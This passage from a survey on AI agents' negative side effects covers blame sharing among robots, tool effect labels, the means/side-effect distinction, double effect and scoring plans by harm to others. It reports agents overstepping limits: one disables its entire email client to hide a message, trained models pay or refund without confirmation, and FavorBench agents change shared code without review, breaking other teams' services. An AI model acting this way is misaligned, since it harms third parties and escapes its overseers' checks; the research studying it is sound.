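All of these methods can add a missing penalty to the agent's model, but none can add a fact that the model doesn't record. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), an earlier short paper on the method, assumes that the harm correlates with something the model already records. The 2022 experiments included a test without this assumption. When the robot's model did not record the type of surface, the robot received a penalty for pushing the box in some places but not in others, and could not tell these places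 apart. The penalty it learned was therefore a poor guide to where pushing the box did harm. A designer would first have to add the surface type to the model, as with the splash missing from the self-driving car's model, or a person could move the rug.

### Harm that several agents cause together

Several agents can together cause a side effect that none of them would cause alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no trouble, but several at once can block the corridor for the people who work there. A complaint about the blockage does not show which robot should change its route. Saisubramanian and colleagues listed this as an open problem in their survey.

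*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides the joint penalty among the robots. Each robot first plans its own task alone. A central program then calculates the penalty for all the plans together and gives each robot a share of it. Each robot plans again with its share as a second objective, so the robots don't have to solve one large planning problem together.

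The share depends on how much each robot could have done about the harm. For robot i in joint state s, the program finds the lowest joint penalty that would have resulted if only that robot had been carrying something else. It then calculates

bᵢ(s) = ½ [R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)]

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) × bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s).

Here R_N(s) is the actual joint penalty and R* is the largest possible one. The minimum is over the reachable states s′ that differ from s only in features that robot i controls and that affect the harm, such as the size of its shelf. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and Bᵢ(s) is robot i's share.

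Suppose the penalty is 0 with one large shelf in the corridor, 6 with two and 10 with three. Robots A and B carry large shelves and robot C a small one. If A had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have dropped from 6 to 0, so b is ½(10 + 6) = 8 for A, and the same for B. Robot C could not have lowered the penalty, so its b is ½(10 + 0) = 5. The shares are about 2.3 for A, 2.3 for B and 1.4 for C. The robots that could have prevented the harm get more of the blame, but the one that could not still gets nearly a quarter. Including R* keeps every b positive and makes the shares more equal.

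The paper reports tests of the method in simulations of the warehouse, a shared kitchen and a group of underwater robots that can damage coral when several carry chemical samples past it. The method reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the fullest version of the method took about 6 minutes on the coral problem but almost 5 hours on the kitchen one.

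In a test with two real robots, the share of states with a side effect fell from 40.33 to 10.33 per cent. An older method, which measures each robot's contribution more directly, reduced it only to 38.86 per cent. The layout made some harm unavoidable. A test with two robots on one map is limited evidence of how the method would perform in a busy warehouse.

The central program can't divide blame among the agents without a penalty function for their joint harm. Designers have to write that function or learn it from people's complaints, so blame assignment is useful only after somebody has noticed the harm, such as a blocked corridor.

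### Labelling what tools do

Developers of language-model agents can provide some of the missing information in advance, because they know what each tool is for. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office called EffectWorld in which every tool is labeled by its effect. A "pure" tool only calculates something, a "read" tool looks at data, a "write" tool makes a change the agent can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something the agent can't undo. Sending an email counts as destructive, since the recipients will have read it. Each tool also has a list of the records it reads and changes, and a mark showing whether using it twice has the same result as using it once.

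With these labels, a program can replay and check all of an agent's actions without a human judge. The agent passes only if it got the user's confirmation for every destructive action, read each record before changing it, and did not repeat an action such as sending an email. The program also fails any run that changed something outside the goal. Before training, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, changed unrelated items in 10 per cent of the office tasks and took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks.

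Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on correct examples. Its success rate rose from 52.6 to 99.2 per cent on familiar kinds of office task, and from 51.7 to 81.5 per cent on a harder set that included new kinds. On a simulated online shop with tools that were new to the model, the rate rose from 74.4 to 82.6 per cent.

In the shop, however, the trained model was also more reckless. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, and two trained versions did so 24 and 37 times. Three other small models went from 1 or 2 such actions to between 6 and 45 after training. Training had apparently taught the models to ask before using particular office tools, but not before irreversible actions in general.

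One reason may be that the models never saw the labels, only general rules such as "confirm before any irreversible action". When the researchers added the labels to the tools' descriptions and renamed some tools during training, unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Training on examples of bad behaviour did not help much either. One method cut unconfirmed actions to 5, but overall success in the shop fell by 16.6 percentage points.

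All four models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better. The simulated user also approved any proposal it recognised, even one to delete the wrong meeting, so a confirmed action could still be harmful.

Labels seem worth adding, if only because a program can use them to catch mistakes, but they give the type of an effect and not its consequences. For example, an agent that sees a "destructive" label on a delete command knows to ask first, but it can't tell from the label that a colleague's program reads the file every night.

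### Learning from what breaks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test with twenty researchers in which language-model agents had their own email accounts and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. One agent was under pressure to keep information in an email confidential but had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its whole email client instead, and did not properly check that the information was gone.

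The agent appears to have overlooked that all of its other email relied on the client, so it lost far more than one message. It also appears to have assumed that the message itself relied on the client, but an email provider normally keeps messages on its own servers. A "destructive" label on the command would have warned of danger but would not have corrected either mistake, while checking the mailbox from another program would have exposed the second.

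Software teams find such dependencies with automated tests that fail when a change breaks something elsewhere. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies whether agents can learn from these failures. In its benchmark, FavorBench, two agents with separate tasks share a code repository, and one often changes a shared file without the usual review to help the other. The paper calls this a favour. Other teams' services use the same files, but those teams have no agent there to object.

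In one task, an agent needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100. Its partner can raise the limit for everyone, which breaks another team's service, or add a separate limit for the service that needs it. The tests that the agents can run pass either way. When the agents were GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash or Gemini 3.7 Flash and got no feedback about the other teams, between 25.0 and 75.2 per cent of favours on such tasks did harm. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, at most 1.4 per cent did, so a capable agent can often find the safe change without feedback.

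The researchers then tried three remedies with GPT-6 Luna, each on 200 tasks. Under the harm penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, and they saw how many had failed. With raw feedback, they lost no points but saw the failed tests, the error messages and the files that had caused the failures. Causal feedback also identified the exact line or setting that, when restored, made the test pass again. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

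| Condition | Favours per 100 tasks | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5 | 43.9% | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Harm penalty | 70.5 | 24.1% | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5 | 25.5% | 21.0 | 61.5 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0 | 20.7% | 18.0 | 69.0 |

The penalty and the causal feedback prevented about the same amount of harm, but agents did fewer favours under the penalty, and in at least one case an agent withheld a change that would have been safe. With causal feedback, they did more favours than before and more often chose the safe version. This is likely because an agent that knows which setting broke which service can make the change differently, while one that knows only that it lost points can protect itself by doing less.

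The extra help has a drawback, since every favour still bypassed review. The agents also found out about each harm only after causing it. The benchmark restored the repository before the next task, but on a live system the first failure would have affected real users.

### Effects that feedback misses

Feedback is least reliable for rare effects. If an action does harm once in 1,000 uses, the chance that 500 trials show no harm is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the agent would learn a penalty of zero. The method with slack assumes that a harmful action does harm every time, so this problem does not arise in its experiments.

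A side effect can also be rare where the designers test but more common elsewhere. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. No amount of feedback from homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would have revealed it.

Delayed effects are difficult because the agent has to connect the harm with something it did long before. The method with slack assigns each penalty to one action in one state and assumes that the harm appears immediately. It cannot represent a rug that survives one crossing but wears out after a hundred, unless someone can divide the damage into a fixed amount per crossing. The survey also mentions slower harms, such as the effects of a system's decisions on the climate, people's health or their ability to think for themselves.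 By the time anyone notices these harms, the agent may have taken millions of other actions that could equally have caused them.

Distant effects fall on people who are not there to give feedback. The person correcting the robot sees the rug but not the neighbour downstairs who hears the box scraping across the floor. In FavorBench, tests stood in for the absent teams, so the feedback covered only what those tests checked. If an agent breaks something the tests don't check, or harms someone who doesn't know an agent was involved, it will receive no complaint and will treat the action as safe the next time.

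## Separating a plan's goal and means from its side effects

An agent can have a complete list of its plan's effects and still not know which ones it can safely undo. Suppose the agent deletes a paper to free disk space and then tries to clean up after itself. The missing paper is on the list, so the agent copies it back, and the disk is as full as before. Removing the paper was a means because the plan relied on it to free the space, whereas a side effect contributes nothing to the goal.

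Klassen and colleagues' definition of a side effect also covers a plan's means, because it excludes only what the goal explicitly asks for. In their formal version, every fluent that was true before the plan and false after it counts as a side effect, whatever the goal. This does little harm when a planner is choosing between plans, since it is reasonable to prefer a means that changes less, but it causes problems when the agent has to decide what to reverse.

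### Intention and foresight

Philosophers draw a similar line between what people intend and what they merely foresee. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. People settle on plans in advance, and those plans shape what they do next.

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* describes the standard illustration, in which two bomber pilots want to weaken the enemy and know that their bombs will kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber attacks the school itself because the deaths will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber attacks a nearby munitions plant, and the children's deaths contribute nothing to his plan.

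For Bratman, an intention guides further planning in ways that an expectation does not. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be at school, avoid ordering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and change his target if they move to another building. Strategic Bomber knows as much about the children but does none of this, because his plan works just as well if they leave before the raid. Similarly, an agent that deletes a paper to free space has reason to check that the paper is gone and to stop a synchronising program from restoring it. It has no reason to stop the paper's author from finding a copy elsewhere.

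### The side-effect problem in logic

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to capture this behaviour in a formal logic. An agent chooses among the futures it believes possible, and its goals are whatever holds in all the futures it has chosen. Suppose the agent wants an old log file deleted and believes that, without the log, the administrator cannot trace last week's fault. The administrator is then unable to trace the fault in every future the agent has chosen, so this outcome is also one of the agent's goals. In symbols, Goal(p) and Believes(p → q) together imply Goal(q). In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side-effect or package-deal problem, and they list as a property of intention that an agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

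Cohen and Levesque answer that an intention also requires commitment. The agent must keep the goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. If the agent learns that the administrator has a copy of the log, it stops expecting the trouble and doesn't try to cause the trouble by other means. This shows that the agent was committed only to removing the log.

This works only if the agent's belief can change. An agent that will always believe that p brings q with it will keep both goals for equally long, so its commitments don't distinguish them. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, avoid many such problems by treating intentions as basic, alongside beliefs and goals, instead of defining them in terms of the other two. Both logics describe a reasonable agent's intentions, but a designer also needs a procedure for finding the means in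 a particular plan.

### Deleting an effect from the plan

A planner can use simulation to find which effects of a plan are means to its goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives a test for plans that end with the goal fact e true. The planner deletes an effect m from some of the plan's actions, leaves everything else unchanged, and simulates the result. If e is false at the end for at least one choice of actions, m is a means to e. When the missing effect makes a later action impossible, the simulation skips that action and continues.

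The test has to try deleting an effect from different sets of actions, because effects can substitute for each other or cancel out. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the light from only one of these actions leaves the object visible, since the other still lights it. Deleting the light from both makes the object invisible, so light is a means. But always deleting every occurrence of an effect would also give wrong results. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effect of both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting the effect of one press changes that state.

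The number of ways to delete an effect grows exponentially with the number of actions that share it. If ten actions share an effect, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to delete it. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking whether a plan uses harm as a means is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. But most effects in a short plan occur only once or twice, which makes the test quick.

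### Means and side effects on the disk

In the disk example, other files take up 83 per cent of the disk, the paper 8 and the log 4. With neither file compressed,

disk use = 83 + 8p + 4l,

where p is 1 if the paper is on the disk and 0 if it is not, and l does the same for the log. Suppose the agent copies the paper to tape and then deletes it from the disk.

| Change | Final disk use without this change | Role | Result of reversing it afterwards |
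|---|---|---|---|
| Paper no longer on disk | 95% | means | disk use returns to 95% |
| Less free tape | 87% | mere side effect | disk use stays at 87% |
| Paper now on tape | 87% | mere side effect | disk use stays at 87%, but no copy of the paper is left |

The tape copy is a side effect only because the goal covers nothing except disk use. An agent that erased the copy to undo this side effect would destroy the paper. If the designer adds "the paper is not lost" to the goal, the plan fails without the tape copy, so the copy becomes a means.

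The test also requires the model to calculate disk use from the files on the disk. Listing every consequence by hand instead would leave out which effects cause which others. For example, if a designer listed the paper's removal and the fall in disk use as separate effects of the delete action, taking the removal out of the list would leave the fall in place, and the test would wrongly classify the removal as a side effect.

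A plan may need a means only temporarily. Weld and Etzioni describe a software agent that uncompresses old mail files to search for a message, then compresses them again. Uncompressing is a means because the search fails without it, but reversing it after the search does no damage. In the disk example, the paper must stay off the disk for as long as the user needs the space. A planner can tell these cases apart by adding the reversing step to the end of the plan and simulating the plan again.

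The agent can reverse a mere side effect at any time, as long as the reversal leaves the means intact. Suppose it deletes the only copy of a paper to free disk space. The loss of that copy is a mere side effect. Restoring the paper to the disk would undo the loss but fill the disk again, so the agent could save a recovered copy to tape instead.

Weld and Etzioni's planner could also try to put the paper back if a user had asked it to restore files. Their rule exempts only changes that the goal logically requires, and disk use can be lowered without deleting this particular paper. But the planner must still meet the original goal when it adds clean-up steps, so it would restore the paper only if it could keep disk use below 90 per cent, for instance by compressing both files. An agent that treats cleaning up as a new task after finishing the old one is more likely to undo the original goal.

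### A causal definition of intention

The deletion test needs a fixed plan and a stated goal, and an agent that has learned from rewards may have neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value to the agent of an action's possible results. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have no reason to act if that thing were already settled.

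Let U(a) be the expected utility of the action a that the agent takes. Let U(a′; O←a) be the expected utility of an alternative a′ if the outcomes O still turn out as they would have after a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O if

U(a) ≤ max U(a′; O←a)

and no smaller part of O satisfies this condition. The maximum is over a set of alternatives that the modeller chooses.

Suppose the agent gains 10 points for disk use below 90 per cent, loses 1 point per action and is indifferent to the paper. Deleting the paper without a backup earns 9. If the paper were already off the disk, doing nothing would earn 10, so the agent intends to affect whether the paper is on the disk. If the paper instead counted as lost but still took up space, doing nothing would earn 0, less than 9, so the agent does not intend the loss. This agrees with the deletion test.

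The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several sufficient reasons for an action. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and he would plant it to kill either one alone. He would therefore still plant it if one of the deaths were going to happen whatever he did. He would not plant it if that were true of both deaths, so he intends both.

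Which effects count as intended can also depend on the alternatives considered. Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, funds a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both. If the alternatives include a programme that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, he intends to support only the schools, because if 5 schools were guaranteed either way, he would switch to the other programme for its extra clinic. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often favour comparing with doing nothing, but accept that people may disagree about the right model.

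An agent can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) therefore say that the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found that this rule can give the wrong answer, using the example of a program that recommends videos and earns reward when people watch. The best outcome for the program is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot influence. Under the 2018 rule, the program intends people to watch only in that case, and not when it keeps them watching with addictive videos. Ward and colleagues correct this by holding an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent acted in order to cause it. They proved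 that, under their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision causes.

One proposed test for agents whose goals nobody can inspect is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help, but gave advice about aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was coming. This suggests that the purpose of the first answer was to get the user help.

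The test is less reliable when the guarantee gives the agent new information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which made the danger easier to detect. Applied literally, however, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

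### Double effect in planning

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle that sometimes permits harm as a side effect where it would forbid the same harm as a means. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into conditions that a program can check. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its net benefit must exceed a threshold. The agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and the bad effects must not be the means to the good ones.

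They ran the program on two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. The program permitted the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the condition about means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a cruder test for means than the deletion test. To check whether one effect is a means to another, they remove every statement about the objects involved in the first. In the disk example, this removes every statement about the paper, including the statement that it was deleted, so both the paper's absence and its permanent loss would count as means to free space. An agent using this test would wrongly conclude that it could not save the paper without giving up its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord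 accept that the definition is far from perfect.

Another rule, sketched for STRIPS-style plans, treats anything an earlier action requires as a means to a later action's effects. In a plan that prints a letter and then deletes a file, "the printer has paper" would be a means to freeing disk space. Lindner and colleagues object that this rule ignores how different actions can serve different parts of a goal.

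Their own version of the doctrine uses the deletion test but considers only harms that still exist when the plan ends. An agent could therefore use a harm as a means and still pass if it repaired the harm before finishing. A designer who does not want repair to excuse the harm can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true forever, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for a related rule.

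### How finely to describe an effect

All of these tests depend on which facts the modeller chooses to represent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a trolley on a loop of track. The agent diverts the trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model records being hit and dying as separate facts, the agent intends the man to be hit but not to die. If one fact covers both, the agent intends his death.

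Lindner and colleagues' model of the pushing case uses a single value to represent the man being dead on the track. If his position and his death were separate facts, deleting the death would still leave his body in the trolley's way, so the test would classify his death as a side effect. Their program would still reject the push, but only because they also marked pushing as bad in itself. Splitting one fact into two can therefore make these tests permit a harm that a designer relies on them to forbid.

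The finer description is usually better for mitigation. If the disk model has a single fact for "the paper is gone for good", that fact is the means of freeing space, so the agent has no side effect to repair. With separate facts for the disk copy and the tape copy, the agent can tell that the plan requires deleting only the disk copy, so it can preserve the paper on tape and still free the space.

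### Foreseen harm

A harm can be a side effect and still be unacceptable. Suppose free space is worth 5 points and losing the paper subtracts 3. Deleting the paper without a backup passes Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect, because the loss is not a means and the total is positive. Their version does not require the best available plan, so it permits the loss even if archiving the paper first would take only one more step. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list a further condition, that an action with bad effects must be unavoidable, which would seem to rule this plan out. They left this condition out of their program because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives.

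*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends the distinction between intended and foreseen effects because people have a closer relation to the effects they intend. That may be a good reason to judge two people differently, but someone whose work is destroyed loses the same work whether the loss was intended or only foreseen. The law does not always excuse foreseen harm either. Ward and colleagues cite the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber's purpose is not to kill the passengers, but their deaths are almost certain, so the bomber indirectly intends murder.

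Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. For an action compared with one alternative, their formula is

blame = d × (N − c) / N.

Here d is how much the action raises the probability of the harm compared with the alternative, and c is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it costs no more. N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action, determines how much the extra cost reduces the blame. Suppose N is 10 and archiving the paper before deleting it costs 1 extra point. Deleting it without a backup makes the loss certain instead of impossible, so d is 1 and the blame relative to archiving first is 1 × (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.9, although the agent never intended the loss. If archiving cost 8 extra points, the blame would fall to 0.2.

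## Deciding which side effects are too harmful

Once an agent has listed its plan's side effects, it needs a way to compare them. Most people would rather lose some free tape than the only copy of a paper, but a planning model does not contain that preference unless a designer adds it as a score. The simplest score counts changes, so the designer doesn't need to know what people want. Better scores require the designer to know what other people may want to do, how they would do it, how much they would lose if they couldn't, or what they believe.

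### Counting changed fluents

Klassen and colleagues define three classes of side effect for STRIPS-style plans. The simplest is the fluent side effect, a fluent that the plan changes although the goal does not require the change. A plan is "fluent-preserving" if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

In the disk example, a planner using this score destroys the only copy of the paper, even if its model records backups. Deleting the paper changes only one of the fluents that actions set directly, on-disk(paper), while archiving it first also changes backed-up(paper). The designer could give some fluents more weight than others, but would have to know which changes people object to.

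### Other agents' goals and policies

Klassen and colleagues argue that stopping someone else from doing something is an important kind of harm. They assume that one agent carries out its whole plan before anyone else acts, as when flatmates cook one after another in a shared kitchen.

A plan π has a goal side effect on agent i if i could reach some goal Ĝ before the plan, using its own actions, but cannot reach it afterwards. The designer lists the pairs of goals and agents to protect and gives each pair a weight w. The score is

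score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i) × [i can no longer reach Ĝ after π],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.

If each weight is the probability that agent i acts next and wants Ĝ, the score is the probability that the plan blocks the next agent's goal. A weight can also measure how important it is that a goal stays achievable, which suits goals that people rarely pursue, such as leaving by the fire exit.

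Because the definition refers to each agent's own actions, it covers people who are less able than the acting agent. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person can't. Measures based only on what the acting agent can still do would miss this side effect.

A plan has a policy side effect if another agent could reach Ĝ by following a policy ρ before the plan, but not afterwards. The score has the same form, with policies in place of agents. A plan that blocks a goal also blocks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can block one policy and leave the goal reachable by another.

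In the disk example, suppose the author will want to read the paper and an administrator will want to read the log. Each normally opens the file directly but can also restore files from tape and uncompress them. With every weight set to 1, the four plans score as follows.

| Plan | Changed fluents | Blocked goals | Blocked policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(paper) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| archive(paper), delete(paper) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
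| compress(paper), compress(log) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| delete(log), compress(paper) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Counting only blocked policies gives archiving the paper the same score as destroying it, because either way the author can't open it as usual. Counting blocked goals instead separates the two cases, but leaves out the trouble of restoring or uncompressing a file. A designer can combine both measures, for example by giving 10 points for each blocked goal and 1 for each blocked policy. The plans then score 11, 1, 2 and 12, so the planner archives the paper before deleting it.

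### Turning the scores into costs

Many existing planners can find the plan with the lowest total cost. Klassen and colleagues therefore translate each problem into one in which every side effect forces the planner to take a costly action. For fluent side effects, the translation works like this:

1. The ordinary actions cost nothing and are available only until the planner takes a special action called "end".
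2. The planner can take "end" only when the original goal is true.
3. After "end", the planner has to check every fluent that is not part of the goal. The check is free if the fluent has its original value and costs 1 if it has changed.
4. The new goal is to have taken "end" and checked all these fluents.

The total cost equals the number of fluent side effects, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest. Since ordinary actions have zero cost, the planner will add any number of steps to avoid a single fluent side effect. A designer who cares about time would have to give those actions a cost too.

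For policy side effects, the planner has to check whether a policy would still work. The designer supplies the policy as a plan, and the program works backwards from its goal to find what must be true before each step. If φ is what must be true after action a, then what must be true before it is

R(φ, a) = (φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a),

provided that a deletes nothing in φ. Suppose a raccoon plans to walk from square A through square B to a fountain. Before the last step it must be at B, and the fountain's square must be free of oil. Before the step to B it must be at A, and both squares ahead must be free of oil. The policy works if any of these conditions holds, or if the raccoon is already at the fountain. The translation adds a free check for each condition and a check with cost w that is always available. The cheapest plan uses the costly check only when no free one is possible.

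For goal side effects, no policy is given, so the planner has to look for one as part of its own plan. An action called "clone" replaces "end" and saves a copy of the state in which the original goal became true. For each pair on the list, an action called "reset" then restores that copy and lets the planner use agent i's actions. If the planner reaches Ĝ, the check adds no penalty. Otherwise, it adds a penalty of w.

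The score evaluates each goal separately because "reset" restores the same state each time. If a robot leaves enough milk for only one of two flatmates, both goals count as reachable, although only one flatmate will get any. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for sequences of later goals or for agents acting at the same time.

### The leaking truck

In the wildlife example, a robot truck leaves oil on some squares, and animals cannot enter them. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares.

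Minimising blocked goals saved two of the three goals that the ordinary plan blocked, but planning took 38.0 seconds instead of 0.5. Minimising changed fluents took 20.2 seconds and reduced the changes from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. Every oily square adds the same amount to the count of changed fluents, so the truck has no reason to prioritise cleaning the ones on the animals' routes.

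Minimising blocked policies took 6.5 seconds and left one policy blocked. A policy that still works also reaches its goal, so this plan must have kept two goals reachable as well, and finding it took about a sixth of the time. Part of the difference in time may come from the software, since the version for goals needed a different planner that could handle conditional effects.

The researchers also adapted standard planning problems. In one, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted tile. In another, hoists move crates into depots. The table compares one problem of each kind with the wildlife example.

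| Problem | Goals blocked by ordinary plan | Goals blocked when minimising changed fluents | Goals blocked when minimising blocked goals | Policies blocked by ordinary plan | Policies blocked when minimising blocked policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor painting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Crate storage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The number of changes a plan makes is an unreliable guide to harm. In the floor-painting problem, minimising changed fluents reduced the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan. In the crate problem, the same approach kept both of the goals that the ordinary plan had blocked achievable.

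There is also little evidence that the goal score helps. Ordinary planning blocked a goal in only 5 of the 12 problems, and two of those 5 were copies of the crate problem with irrelevant objects added. The method also scales badly on these copies. With three times as many objects, the time to find a plan that changes the fewest fluents rose from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds.

### Other agents' future welfare

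A goal that takes ten times as long to reach still counts as reachable. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, use a finer measure for reinforcement learning, the total reward that other agents can expect after the learning agent has finished. Let V(s) be the expected future reward of another agent from state s. The learning agent may be unsure what others want, so it considers several possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). Its own reward r becomes

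r′(s, a, s′) = α₁ r(s, a, s′), plus γ α₂ F(s′) if s′ ends the task.

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own task and the others' welfare count. F can take three forms:

- the average, Σ P(V) V(s′);
- the worst case, min V(s′);
- losses only, Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

An agent that considers the average or worst-case effect on others also gains from helping them. An agent that counts only losses gains nothing by leaving anyone better off than at the start, so a benefit to one person cannot offset a loss to another. In one test, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If it uses the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found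 it, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

The main experiment used a simulated kitchen. The table gives the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's, compared with doing each task from the starting state without regard for others.

| Task | Agent ignores the future | Agent considers its own future tasks | Agent considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: closing the fridge keeps the food fresh | 0, next cook cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
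| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, next cook cannot finish | 1, next cook cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is shorter | 0, next cook cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent that imagines itself as the next cook wipes off the peanut but doesn't disinfect the kitchen, because it has no allergy. If it considers the actual next cook, who is allergic, it takes one more step and disinfects the kitchen so that person can cook.

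Too much care for other agents can lower the average reward. In another test, two agents shared the key to a factory. With a small α₂, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which took almost no extra effort and helped the second agent a great deal. With a large α₂, it also carried materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two fell. This is to be expected, because with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10 an agent will take up to ten extra steps to save another agent one.

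With this approach, an agent that is wrong about what others want may do harm while trying to help. The agent also receives the welfare score only when it finishes, so it may put off finishing to avoid a bad score. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with the average form of the score if every step lowers the agent's total reward, future rewards count fully and the task can be finished. They have no general way to handle rewards on different scales. If one person's rewards run to thousands and another's to single digits, the first person dominates the average.

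### What other people know and believe

An agent can harm people without physical damage by changing what they know or believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such a change an epistemic side effect if the agent's objective did not specify it. For example, someone who secretly eats a cake leaves a flatmate falsely believing there will be cake after dinner, and someone who changes a shared password leaves the others unable to log in. Even a true belief can do harm, for example if an assistant tells its user that a shopping centre is open and the user catches an infection there.

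To account for beliefs, the agent replaces V(s′) in the welfare score with V(h, s′), where h is everything the other person has observed. Two people in the same kitchen can then have different prospects if only one of them saw the robot move the plates. The researchers tested this with a simulated robot and a person who could not see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. The table shows how many points the person lost because of the robot, counting 1 point for each extra step plus penalties for injury or illness.

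| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person needs utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person needs dishes and will check one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
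| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three cases, the robot that considered the person's observations put everything back where the person expected it, and lost four points by doing so. However, the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. A robot would have to learn the policies of real people, whose beliefs are harder to observe than physical damage such as a broken vase.

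The last case shows a weakness of judging beliefs only by their consequences. The robot prevents the illness by closing the cupboard, so the person never learns about the food. Many people would rather know that the food is there and has expired. This approach also doesn't penalize a false belief that doesn't harm the person.

A planner can instead score beliefs directly. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith do this in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* by turning preferences such as "Bob knows where the object is" into action costs. In one of their test problems, eight agents each start with a secret they can share. Given preferences for every agent to hold true beliefs, the planner found a plan that met 63 of the 128 preferences and took 19 steps instead of 4. At most 64 could be met, because half contradicted the other half. But a general preference for true beliefs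 also rewards spreading secrets, so the designer still has to decide who should know what.

### Asking which features may change

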